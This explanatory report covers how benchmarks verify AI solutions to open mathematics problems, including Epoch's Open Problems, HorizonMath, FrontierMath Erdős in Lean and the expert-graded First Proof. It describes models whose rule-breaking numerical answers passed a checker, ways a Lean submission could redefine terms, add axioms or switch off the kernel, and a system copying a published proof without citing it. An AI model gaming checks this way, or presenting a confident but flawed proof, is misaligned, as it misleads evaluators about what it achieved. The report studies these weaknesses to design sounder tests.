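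Much of the calculation was not rigorous. They didn't control the rounding errors, and they used an algorithm to recognise exact numbers behind long decimals. This was acceptable because they could prove at the end that the polynomial had the right group. In a final-answer test, guessing the exact value behind a decimal might count as a shortcut solution. Here the contribution is the polynomial, which is valid however they found it.

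According to Epoch's earlier survey of the problem's difficulty, 5 to 10 mathematicians had seriously tried it, and an expert would need 3 to 12 months to solve it. Huang and colleagues began at a workshop in late May 2026 and finished in about ten weeks. They used Claude and ChatGPT models to search the literature, write code, rule out other approaches and devise computational strategies.

### How Epoch chooses and tests the problems

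Epoch AI released a pilot of Open Problems with 14 problems in January 2026, and the collection had 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, often from their own research. According to a call for problems on the website 3Blue1Brown, each contributor receives a paid contract to supply a write-up, a precise prompt, a verifier with test cases, and answers to a short survey.

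An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews the proposals and ranks them by importance. Epoch AI defines four tiers:

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | The problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this. |
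| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know, and the result could be among the year's best. |

When in doubt, the board picks the lower tier, because it would rather not downgrade a problem after someone has solved it. Ranking problems in advance also makes it harder to dismiss or exaggerate a problem's importance once it is solved.

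An unsolved problem has no known solution on which to test a verifier, so Epoch tests the verifier on a variant with known solutions. For the $M_{23}$ problem, the variant was to find a polynomial of degree 22 with the related group $M_{22}$. These "warm-ups" also show whether a model understands the task. In the pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups but made little progress on the real problems. Sometimes they recognised that a problem was open and gave up.

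Many open problems require a method that works for every whole number, and a program can't check every case. For these problems, Epoch asks for an algorithm and runs it on a set of challenge cases, which are numbers that have no known solution and are too large to solve by search. For example, an algorithm that factored certain very large integers within a time limit would almost certainly contain a mathematical breakthrough, although its success on the test integers wouldn't prove that it always works.

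Epoch gives each model four attempts at a problem, with web search, a Python tool and a million tokens of output per attempt. If the verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch adds it to the published total.

Epoch AI keeps the verifiers private but sells access to anyone. OpenAI was still the only buyer when Epoch last reported on this. Epoch owns Open Problems entirely, unlike Tiers 1 to 4, which OpenAI funded. A buyer must tell Epoch and the problem's contributor about any success. Access to a verifier threatens the test less than access to an answer key would, because the verifier contains no solution to copy. However, a buyer can make unlimited attempts, which would help it find any loophole in the verifier.

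### What AI has solved

The first success came from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used the model to construct large hypergraphs that avoid a certain property. Hypergraphs are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. He had wondered whether the same approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the conjecture behind the problem came from a 2019 paper by Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it.

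Epoch removed this problem from the benchmark in July 2026 because it decided the problem had never been notable enough. It had already dropped another in March because a solution wouldn't be worth publishing on its own. So some of the earliest AI solutions were to problems at or below the bottom of the scale. Solutions to more important problems followed. In late July, a proof that came mainly from GPT-5.6 Pro solved a number theory problem in the Solid Result tier.

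In August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, along with matrices that filled all the remaining gaps up to 2,000 rows (Nechita, 2026, *New Hadamard matrices*). He credited two other people and Claude, and described the work as weekend fun. Nechita notes that the post was essentially the matrix itself. Anyone could copy it and check it without reading a proof.

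Deciding who deserved credit for a solution was harder than checking it, since the verifier can only establish that the solution is correct. Epoch provisionally listed the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, because the announcement didn't suggest that the people had supplied the main ideas. It listed the $M_{23}$ problem as solved by humans. One of the mathematicians who solved it had said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions, and another had said that people made some of the most important decisions. In September, Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but didn't work alone.

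### HorizonMath

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a larger and cheaper benchmark. It has 113 problems, 10 of which have known solutions and are used for calibration. AI agents searched the literature for suitable problems, and experts then narrowed the list. The problems and the checking programs are public, so anyone can run the test.

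HorizonMath uses three kinds of check:

1. **Match a number.** The problem defines a constant, for example by an integral, and asks for an exact formula. The program calculates the formula's value and compares it with a reference value of high precision.
2. **Beat a record.** The model must construct something better than the best published example, such as an arrangement of shapes that covers less area.
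3. **Show that something exists.** One problem asks for three 10 × 10 Latin squares, grids in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Laying any two of the squares on top of each other must produce every ordered pair of symbols exactly once.

The first kind needs extra rules, because a model could submit a program that evaluates the integral numerically. The result would match to as many digits as anyone checked, but it would add nothing to what mathematicians already knew. HorizonMath therefore allows only standard functions and constants in a formula, and bans numerical integration, numerical root-finding, infinite series and constants typed in as decimals. A language model reads each submission and rejects those that break the rules.

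GPT-5.4 Pro solved 8 of the 113 problems, or 7%. Another 43 of its answers passed the numerical check but broke the rules, and counting them would have raised its score to 45%. The benchmark's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the language model that enforces the rules, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this model may miss a loophole or reject a legitimate formula.

GPT-5.6 Sol Max had the highest score, with 13 problems solved. Seven were calibration problems and six were new results, three of which GPT-5.4 Pro had also found. Experts verified all six. Four are exact formulas for constants from mathematics and physics. One of these is

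$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.77425,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The formula agrees with the reference value to 140 digits, and the paper also derives it step by step.

The other two results improve on records. One concerns Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before a certain pattern becomes unavoidable. The other concerns 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes, which the solver slides up and down to minimise the total area they cover. The solution reduced that area from 0.1148 to 0.1091.

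### Five digits in the prompt, twenty in the check

For problems that ask for a formula, HorizonMath's prompts give at most five significant figures of the constant. The checker normally requires agreement to twenty digits. If a candidate formula has nothing to do with the constant, the chance that its value agrees to $d$ digits is roughly $10^{-d}$. Among $N$ unrelated candidates, the expected number of chance matches is therefore

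$$N \times 10^{-d}.$$

A computer can generate a billion formulas by combining familiar constants and functions. The table shows how many would match by chance.

| Digits compared | Expected chance matches among a billion formulas |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.00000000001 |

A model given only five digits can find thousands of formulas that fit, but five digits aren't enough to identify which, if any, is right. If it submits one at random, the other fifteen digits will almost certainly expose the mistake. The protection is weaker for constants known less precisely, because the checker can compare only verified digits. With eight digits, about ten of a billion wrong candidates would still match by chance.

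Showing a model all twenty digits would let it adjust its formula until the formula matched them. A formula with four adjustable whole numbers of up to six digits each has about $10^{24}$ versions, and about 10,000 of them would match twenty digits by chance. Agreement to twenty digits is convincing only if the formula is simple or its author chose it without using those digits.

But the prompt also defines the constant, so a model that can run code can often calculate the missing digits itself and then fit a formula to them. For $I_0$, it would only have to evaluate an integral to get the digits. HorizonMath tries to leave out problems that standard fitting algorithms can solve, and Wang and colleagues say only that hiding the digits discourages this kind of fitting. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 50 matching answers that broke the rules when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Max version,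 which ran outside Codex, produced 16 such answers. Being able to run code may explain part of this difference, though the two versions also had different settings.

Even a genuine match to twenty digits doesn't prove a formula, and Wang and colleagues call such a formula a strong conjecture until somebody proves it. Records and constructions don't have this weakness, because the program checks every property the object needs.

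### Problems that may have no solution

A verifier that checks whether an object has the required properties can't confirm that no such object exists. For example, HorizonMath requires a set of three Latin squares that may not exist. If it doesn't, a model that worked this out would get no credit because it would have nothing to submit.

Epoch wanted contributors to be at least 80% sure that each problem had a solution, but many gave uncertain estimates between 50% and 80%. It excludes problems that most experts consider impossible, such as finding a counterexample to a conjecture they believe. It may include a problem on which experts have no firm view, especially if the problem is important. Epoch roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form, because some of the objects may not exist and others may be too large for the verifier. In September 2026,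 it removed a problem after losing confidence that a small enough counterexample existed.

These estimates mean that between 30 and 45 of the 50 problems are solvable. If AI had solved 30, it might have solved anywhere from two-thirds to all of the solvable problems. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Litt concludes that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

### Faulty checks

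A verifier can also reject a correct solution. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. One asked for a surface with an unusually large number of singularities, which are points where the surface isn't smooth. Epoch AI's *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one* describes the other, a problem in the highest tier that asked for a way to decide whether one can untie a knot by passing it through itself just once. Epoch didn't publish the details of the fault, but a verifier of this kind might, for example, reject a correct algorithm because it's too slow to finish the test cases.

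The opposite fault is to accept something weaker than the designers wanted. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* describes a case in which no program seems able to prevent this. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, present qtBench, a set of 29 open problems about counting. In a simplified example, there are five paths through a small grid, and a polynomial,

$$1+2q+q^2+q^3,$$

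shows how many paths should receive each value. One path should get 0, two should get 1, one should get 2 and one should get 3. The task is to find a natural rule that produces these values. The area between the path and the diagonal of the grid is such a rule.

A cheat could reproduce the polynomial exactly by listing the paths in any order and assigning them the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, but this would explain nothing. Cainelli and colleagues asked experts what separates a natural rule from an arbitrary one, and found no formal criterion. They therefore have a language model judge every rule that passes the checker. An expert must then review the rules the model approves, which brings back some of the human judgement that automatic checking was supposed to avoid.

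Computing power can also weaken a check. Epoch chose problems that brute force alone was unlikely to solve, but few had been attempted with the resources of a large company. An ordinary search algorithm running on a supercomputer for a month might find a solution with much less insight than the contributor expected. HorizonMath's triangle record is a milder example. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a program that started from several promising arrangements and repeatedly shifted groups of triangles to reduce the area, although Wang and colleagues had wanted problems that resist standard numerical optimisation. The record is real but is weaker evidence of new mathematical ideas than the $M_{23}$ polynomial.

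### Solutions that were partly known

A problem can also look unsolved because few people know of the solution. In October 2025, OpenAI announced AI solutions to ten problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Binder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, these problems were so obscure that few people had realised the literature already contained their solutions. A benchmark that included such a problem would be contaminated without its designers knowing.

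Epoch AI describes a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques, drawing on a lecture that Terence Tao gave at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In between, a model may find an old paper that contains most of the solution and supply only a missing step.

If a problem really is open, a model can't copy a complete solution, but it can still draw on existing work to varying degrees. Huang and colleagues used an existing algorithm for computing curves to solve the $M_{23}$ problem, which mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Bloom compares mathematical knowledge to a spiky shape with many gaps between the spikes. In his view, AI had so far been very good at filling the gaps with existing ideas, and it remained to be seen whether it could extend the shape outwards. Verification doesn't show which of these a solution does, so experts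 have to read it, and its importance may take years to become clear.

In the same lecture, Tao pointed out that people announce successes but not failures. They also often don't disclose the cost or how much help the model received. A benchmark can correct for unreported failures by setting its list of problems in advance.

### The bias towards constructions

Most important questions in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, and no program can check such a statement by inspecting one object. Romik gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. A verifier could check a counterexample, so a disproof would fit the format of Open Problems, but a proof would not. The benchmark therefore could not have recorded Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. Lean proofs are another way to check solutions to unsolved problems, and they cover many of the questions that Open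 Problems has to leave out.

Epoch worried that AI might be unusually good at constructions, in which case the benchmark would exaggerate its ability. More recent evidence makes this less likely. Binder looked at the 300 open problems that mathematicians mention most often in the titles and abstracts of their papers. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's recent results on these problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. These figures show that AI's successes extend well beyond constructions, but they don't show whether a model finds a given construction easier than a given proof, because they are shares of the solved problems rather than success rates.

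### Why there is no ordinary score

Once somebody publishes a solution to an open problem, the next model can look it up. Epoch therefore retires each problem as soon as a person or an AI solves it. If the problem is to break a record, Epoch retires it the first time someone breaks the record.

This makes percentages misleading. Suppose one model solves 5 of 50 problems, and a later model solves 5 of the remaining 45. The later model has the higher percentage, 11% against 10%, but it wasn't tested on the five problems that the first one solved. Those were probably among the easiest, so the later model may be much better than the percentages suggest. Epoch doesn't report a percentage for each model and prefers to say which tiers of problems AI has begun to solve.

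HorizonMath reports percentages, which were comparable when its designers tested all the models on the same set. Later models' scores won't be comparable with these, because the paper with the six new results is public. A model that copied all six would gain more than 5 percentage points.

Open problems are also running out quickly. By Binder's count, people and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems in the six months to December 2026, more than they resolved from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, about 1% of the top 300 were resolved each year. Among smaller collections, qtBench had two problems solved while Cainelli and colleagues were still writing their paper. Epoch AI (2026) reports that all 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős were open in August and 17 had solutions by 29 October.

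OpenAI's release also gave the number of problems attempted, which such announcements usually omit. According to Leech and colleagues, the model tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved about 63% of the 372 with reported results. That is about 6% of all the problems attempted. The rate may be modest, but a company that can try thousands of problems at once can use up a 50-problem benchmark without targeting it.

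Designers can add new problems, as Epoch does, but failures on the old unsolved ones become harder to interpret. If 10 of 50 problems have no solution and AI solves 30 of the others, half of the remaining 20 are impossible. Progress on the original 50 would then slow even if the models kept improving.

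## Proofs instead of final answers

Grading the whole argument lets a benchmark include general statements that verifiers can't check. A correct answer gets no credit unless the model also justifies it, so even a yes/no question is hard to pass by guessing.

For example, one problem in the second batch of First Proof was to prove or disprove that a heat equation with random noise has at most one statistical equilibrium. A random guess would be right half the time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered correctly that there is at most one, so a program that compared only final answers would have marked it correct. But at the crucial step, its proof assumed that a property held for every starting point, when the result it cited establishes this only for almost every one. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that all three referees recommended rejecting the proof.

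Grading proofs can also reveal differences between models that final answers don't show. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of logic tasks in which a program checks every step. Three older models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1, scored between 87% and 92% on the competition problems of MATH-500. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and DeepSeek 3.1 49%. The two tests also differ in subject, so the need for proofs may explain only part of the difference.

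### What a Lean statement is

In Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, a mathematical claim is a line of code:

```lean
theorem last_digit (n : ℕ) : 7 ^ (4 * n) % 10 = 1 := by
  sorry
```

This states that for every natural number $n$, dividing $7^{4n}$ by 10 leaves a remainder of 1. The solver has to replace the placeholder `sorry` with a proof. Computing $7^{100}$ would settle only the case $n = 25$. To cover every $n$, the solver could show that $7^4 = 2401$ leaves a remainder of 1, and that all powers of such a number do too.

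Stating a claim in Lean requires definitions of all the objects in the claim. Most of these definitions come from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean.

### How FrontierMath Erdős chose its problems

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026. Its problems come from Thomas Bloom's website, which collects questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom chose 65 of these, which became 68 conjectures in Lean.

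Bloom had earlier criticised using the whole website as a benchmark, because many of the problems are obscure and some turned out to be easy. For this set, he looked for the hardest and most interesting ones. Each solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality by August 2026.

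Bloom calls the selection very personal, and it leans towards his own interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. He avoided problems whose solutions would immediately settle another on the list, but one new idea about Sidon sets could still be enough to solve several.

Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch had AI write the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems.

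### Why a disproof counts

A model can earn the point by proving either the conjecture or its negation. Nobody knows in advance which of the two can be proved, and if a benchmark accepted only proofs of the conjecture, any task with a false conjecture would be impossible.

The oldest problem on the list, which Erdős posed in 1931, shows why this matters. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as $\{1, 2, 4, 8\}$. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has $n$ members, its largest member must be no smaller than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra later disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, some sets have a largest member below that fraction of $2^n$.

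Accepting disproofs also allows credit for showing that an object doesn't exist, which verifiers for constructed objects can't give. However, a conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that nobody can prove or disprove it from them.

Questions that ask for a value need to be converted into conjectures that a model can prove or disprove. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Epoch wrote one conjecture for each number. A model could earn three points by proving the correct conjecture and disproving the other two.

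### What the checker demands

Epoch checks submissions with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Epoch AI describes three main requirements:

1. **The identical statement.** The theorem and every definition it depends on must match Epoch's own copy. One conjecture says that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful, which means that the square of each of their prime factors also divides them. Without this check, a submission could redefine "powerful" so that no number qualified, and the conjecture would become trivial.
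2. **Only permitted axioms.** A submission may use Lean's three standard axioms and no others. Otherwise it could declare the conjecture itself to be an axiom and prove it in one line. Leaving `sorry` in place also fails, because Lean treats it as an extra axiom.
3. **A full recheck.** Lean's core, called the kernel, is the part that checks each logical step. A submission can contain code that switches this check off or inserts results that have not passed it. Comparator therefore runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

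The model works in an isolated environment without internet access, and Comparator runs in a separate one. Only the text of the submission passes between them, so the model gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean or Mathlib.

Epoch still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates them. Epoch thinks that Lean surely contains bugs, but that they should very rarely let a false proof through. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another benchmark of research problems in Lean, reduces this risk by requiring two independent checkers to accept each proof.

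### The first results

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can use Lean, algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Four other models solved none: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture in that run, but this didn't count because it cost $405. (Epoch had metered the run at another model's lower prices, since OpenAI had not yet published its own, and corrected the costs afterwards.)

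Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The table includes all completed attempts at the five conjectures that the model solved at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
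| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only problems 74 and 126 count towards the 3% score. The model could solve these two reliably, and by Epoch's first reading it found three distinct arguments for each. Problems 548 and 571 each took three attempts to solve once, so a single attempt per problem can easily miss ones a model is able to solve. But another 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures all failed. Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

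Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, has a surprisingly short proof. It concerns networks of points joined by edges. The conjecture says that a network with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges must contain every tree with $k$ points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the ways to put the points in order and then pick a later point that shares an edge with the first one. If the network has $m$ edges, there are exactly $2m(n-1)!$ ways. The main step, by induction, shows that a network missing some tree with $k$ points has at most $(k-2)\,n!$ ways. Therefore

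$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \quad\text{so}\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2},$$

and a network with more edges can't be missing any such tree.

### What happened to the other problems

People or AI systems had solved 17 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of mathematical results. Epoch AI lists these outside solutions separately, and they don't affect any model's benchmark score.

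None of the models that Epoch had tested by then had training data from after June 2026, so none could have learned the solutions. For newer models, Epoch can drop the conjectures solved before their training ended and compare all models on the rest. This comparison is fair but loses information. If Epoch dropped all 17, GPT-6 Astra would score zero on the other 51, because the two conjectures it solved in the official run are among the 17.

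### When the statement is wrong

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question mathematicians care about. Small slips can change a problem completely. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is also on the list, says that for every whole number $n$ above 2 there are three different positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ with

$$\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{y}+\frac{1}{z}.$$

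If the Lean version covered every $n$ above 0, a model could disprove it with $n = 1$, because the left side would be 4 and the right side can't exceed $1 + 1/2 + 1/3$. Comparator would accept this disproof, even though the real conjecture would still be open.

Ambiguous wording causes subtler problems. An earlier system, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, searched for proofs of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine of them, covering seven problems. Epoch AI counts only four of the seven as unambiguously solved. In one of the others, the system disproved the statement under one reading of "density" and proved it under a second, while it remained open under a third.

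A mathematician therefore still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten results that OpenAI announced in August. This takes much less work than checking a long proof. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with complete Lean proofs, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

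Errors that make a problem too easy are likely to be noticed, because mathematicians will read any solution to a famous conjecture. Under the rules of *OpenFrontiers*, the organisers set a problem aside and review its statement if a submission solves an open problem or proves the opposite of the reference answer. An error that makes a problem harder could go unnoticed for much longer, because a failure to solve it would look ordinary. Epoch was still looking for outside Lean experts to review its statements when it launched the benchmark.

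### Proving and formalising

A model may find a correct proof and still fail to write it in Lean. Published mathematics relies heavily on earlier results, which a paper can cite. If one is missing from Mathlib, the model has to prove it from the results Mathlib has. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked.

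The score therefore measures a mixture of proving and formalising. It may greatly understate how many conjectures a model with a $300 budget could settle on paper. It may also favour arguments that need little existing theory. The proofs for problems 74 and 126 were elementary, and the one for problem 548 was short. This is consistent with such a bias, but three proofs are too few to establish it.

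ProofGrid partly separates the two abilities. Its formal language is simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and its checker tolerates minor slips in notation and reports the first real error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often had a good plan for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out. However, the tasks are exercises in pure logic, while research mathematics needs a large library of earlier results.

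Lean grading also leaves out some valuable results. For example, a model might show that an Erdős problem implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. Mathematicians might then consider the Erdős problem resolved for now, but the model would get no credit on the benchmark.

### Lean or a verifier

Epoch AI uses Lean for the Erdős problems but not for Open Problems, where each problem has its own program, or verifier, to check solutions. Epoch argues that Lean can handle general statements and that a proof it accepts is conclusive, whereas some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence. The code for each verifier must also be written separately and can be faulty, while Lean uses the same checker for every problem.

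Epoch probably did without Lean for Open Problems because formalising takes so much work. Contributors propose questions from their own research, which may involve objects that Mathlib doesn't define. Many of the questions also ask for something that is easier to test than to reason about formally. The mathematicians who found the polynomial for the group $M_{23}$ could submit its 24 coefficients and let algebra software confirm the group, while a Lean proof would probably have been a large project. Similarly, running an algorithm on hard test cases takes far less work than proving formally that it always succeeds.

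The Erdős problems suit Lean better because most are fairly simple to state and are about whole numbers, points and networks. This also makes them a narrow sample of mathematics.

### Problems from unpublished research

First Proof accepts proofs in ordinary mathematical language and has experts grade them. Its problems arose in mathematicians' own research, and the mathematicians had solved them but not yet published the solutions. Most of the first ten were lemmas, smaller results needed to prove a larger theorem (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Each had a known proof of about five pages or less, so unlike an open problem, it was certain to be solvable, and its author knew roughly how hard it was.

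Questions of this kind don't need a short answer. One second-batch problem is to find the probabilities $p$ for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The people who set it had only a partial answer, a proof for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. A system called ProofCouncil proved the inequality for $p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on, and for another family of values that appears to be new. It also found counterexamples for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees accepted this work as correct and novel, although it didn't match the result of the people who set the problem. A program grading the work would have needed a single complete answer to compare it with.

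The organisers ran the first batch in February 2026 as an informal experiment. They published the ten problems along with encrypted solutions and gave everyone about a week. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' own tests, the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of these two turned out to exist already. For another problem, the author's website had once contained a sketch of the proof, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

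OpenAI believed six of its ten solutions were likely correct, though mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of them. Experts had also given its systems feedback, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems a person picked the best of a few attempts. According to Harvard FAS, the entrants collectively solved at least six problems, but some solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much the people involved had contributed.

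### How blind review works

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran all the systems themselves. Each system had up to 24 hours to work on the ten problems, without human help. The problems' authors had first tried them on several models through services that kept none of the data. Those models solved none of the ten problems in the final benchmark, and the organisers dropped two other candidate problems because a model found a result in the literature that led quickly to the solution.

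The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, so referees didn't know which system had written a proof. Two or three experts in the field read each proof, giving most weight to correctness, and chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. A correct proof couldn't fall below minor revisions, however badly written it was. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict.

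The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) says referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

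| System | Batch | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Second | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA Moonshot | Second | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Second | 5 of 10 |
| Momus | Second | 1 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | Third | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Third | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | Third | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | Third | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | Third | 0 of 10 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each worked from a single prompt. The others are harnesses, which call one or more models many times and have them check each other's work. Humanize was the only one built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one second-batch problem because of a technical fault.

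*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. It also notes that "correct" includes proofs with small errors that are easy to fix.

GPT-6 Astra scored 7 out of 10 on First Proof, far above its 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. A Lean requirement may explain some of the difference, but the problems also differ greatly in difficulty. Mathematicians had failed for decades to resolve Bloom's conjectures, whereas the First Proof problems had short proofs that their authors had already found.

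### Penalties and costs

Because the third batch penalised wrong proofs, a system could sometimes do better by submitting nothing, which scored zero.

Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean got four right, but it also gave the referees six wrong proofs to read, compared with Siege's two. If each correct proof scored 1 and each wrong proof −1, Siege would total 1 and MerLean −2.

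The harnesses cost much more than single prompts and didn't always solve more problems. In the second batch, ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the harness solved two more of the nine problems both attempted. In the third batch, according to First Proof, ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra cost $36, and ProofCouncil again solved two more problems. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than the model did from a single prompt.

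### Judgement and labour

Expert verdicts depend partly on who gives them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to build a test for automatic graders from the second batch. After the test's designers dropped the weakest system's proofs, 29 remained, and the referees agreed on only 16 of them. Some disagreements didn't affect the score. One referee called a ProofCouncil proof flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but it would have passed either way. Other proofs fell close to the line between minor and major revisions, a line that Howlett (2026) calls "somewhat murky" in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

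Referees can also make mistakes, especially when a wrong proof looks convincing. The second-batch referees often found that models explained routine steps in detail but passed over the hardest step. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. The referees caught this, but they had to know the paper or check it. In Lean, the model would have had to prove the missing theorem.

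Grading AI-written proofs is slow, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett it is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Thirty experts spent two days grading the 39 second-batch proofs, or about one and a half days of expert time per proof. At that rate, grading ten proofs from one new system would take about 15 days of expert time, while checking them in Lean would need only computing time.

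Unlike Lean, the experts can recognise a promising but incomplete argument and judge whether a proof is new, is readable and credits earlier work fairly. In the third batch, they found the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's.

### Recalled arguments

When a benchmark requires a proof, a model can't score with a remembered number, but it may still remember the argument. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than $\sqrt3$ times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He contributed a variant to First Proof's second batch in which the strip consists of triangles that may stretch or shrink. His theorem doesn't apply directly to this variant, so a solver has to find a new proof or adapt the old one.

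Three systems passed, all by adapting the old proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, including the letters he used as labels, but never cited it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected such a submission immediately, but it passed under First Proof's rules because the mathematics was correct.

Adapting a proof takes real understanding, and Schwartz had anticipated that a model might do so. But he expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The passes are therefore good evidence that the systems could recognise and adapt a known argument, but much weaker evidence that they could have discovered it. ProofCouncil did add a construction of its own in the second half of its proof, built from six triangles, which surprised the referees.

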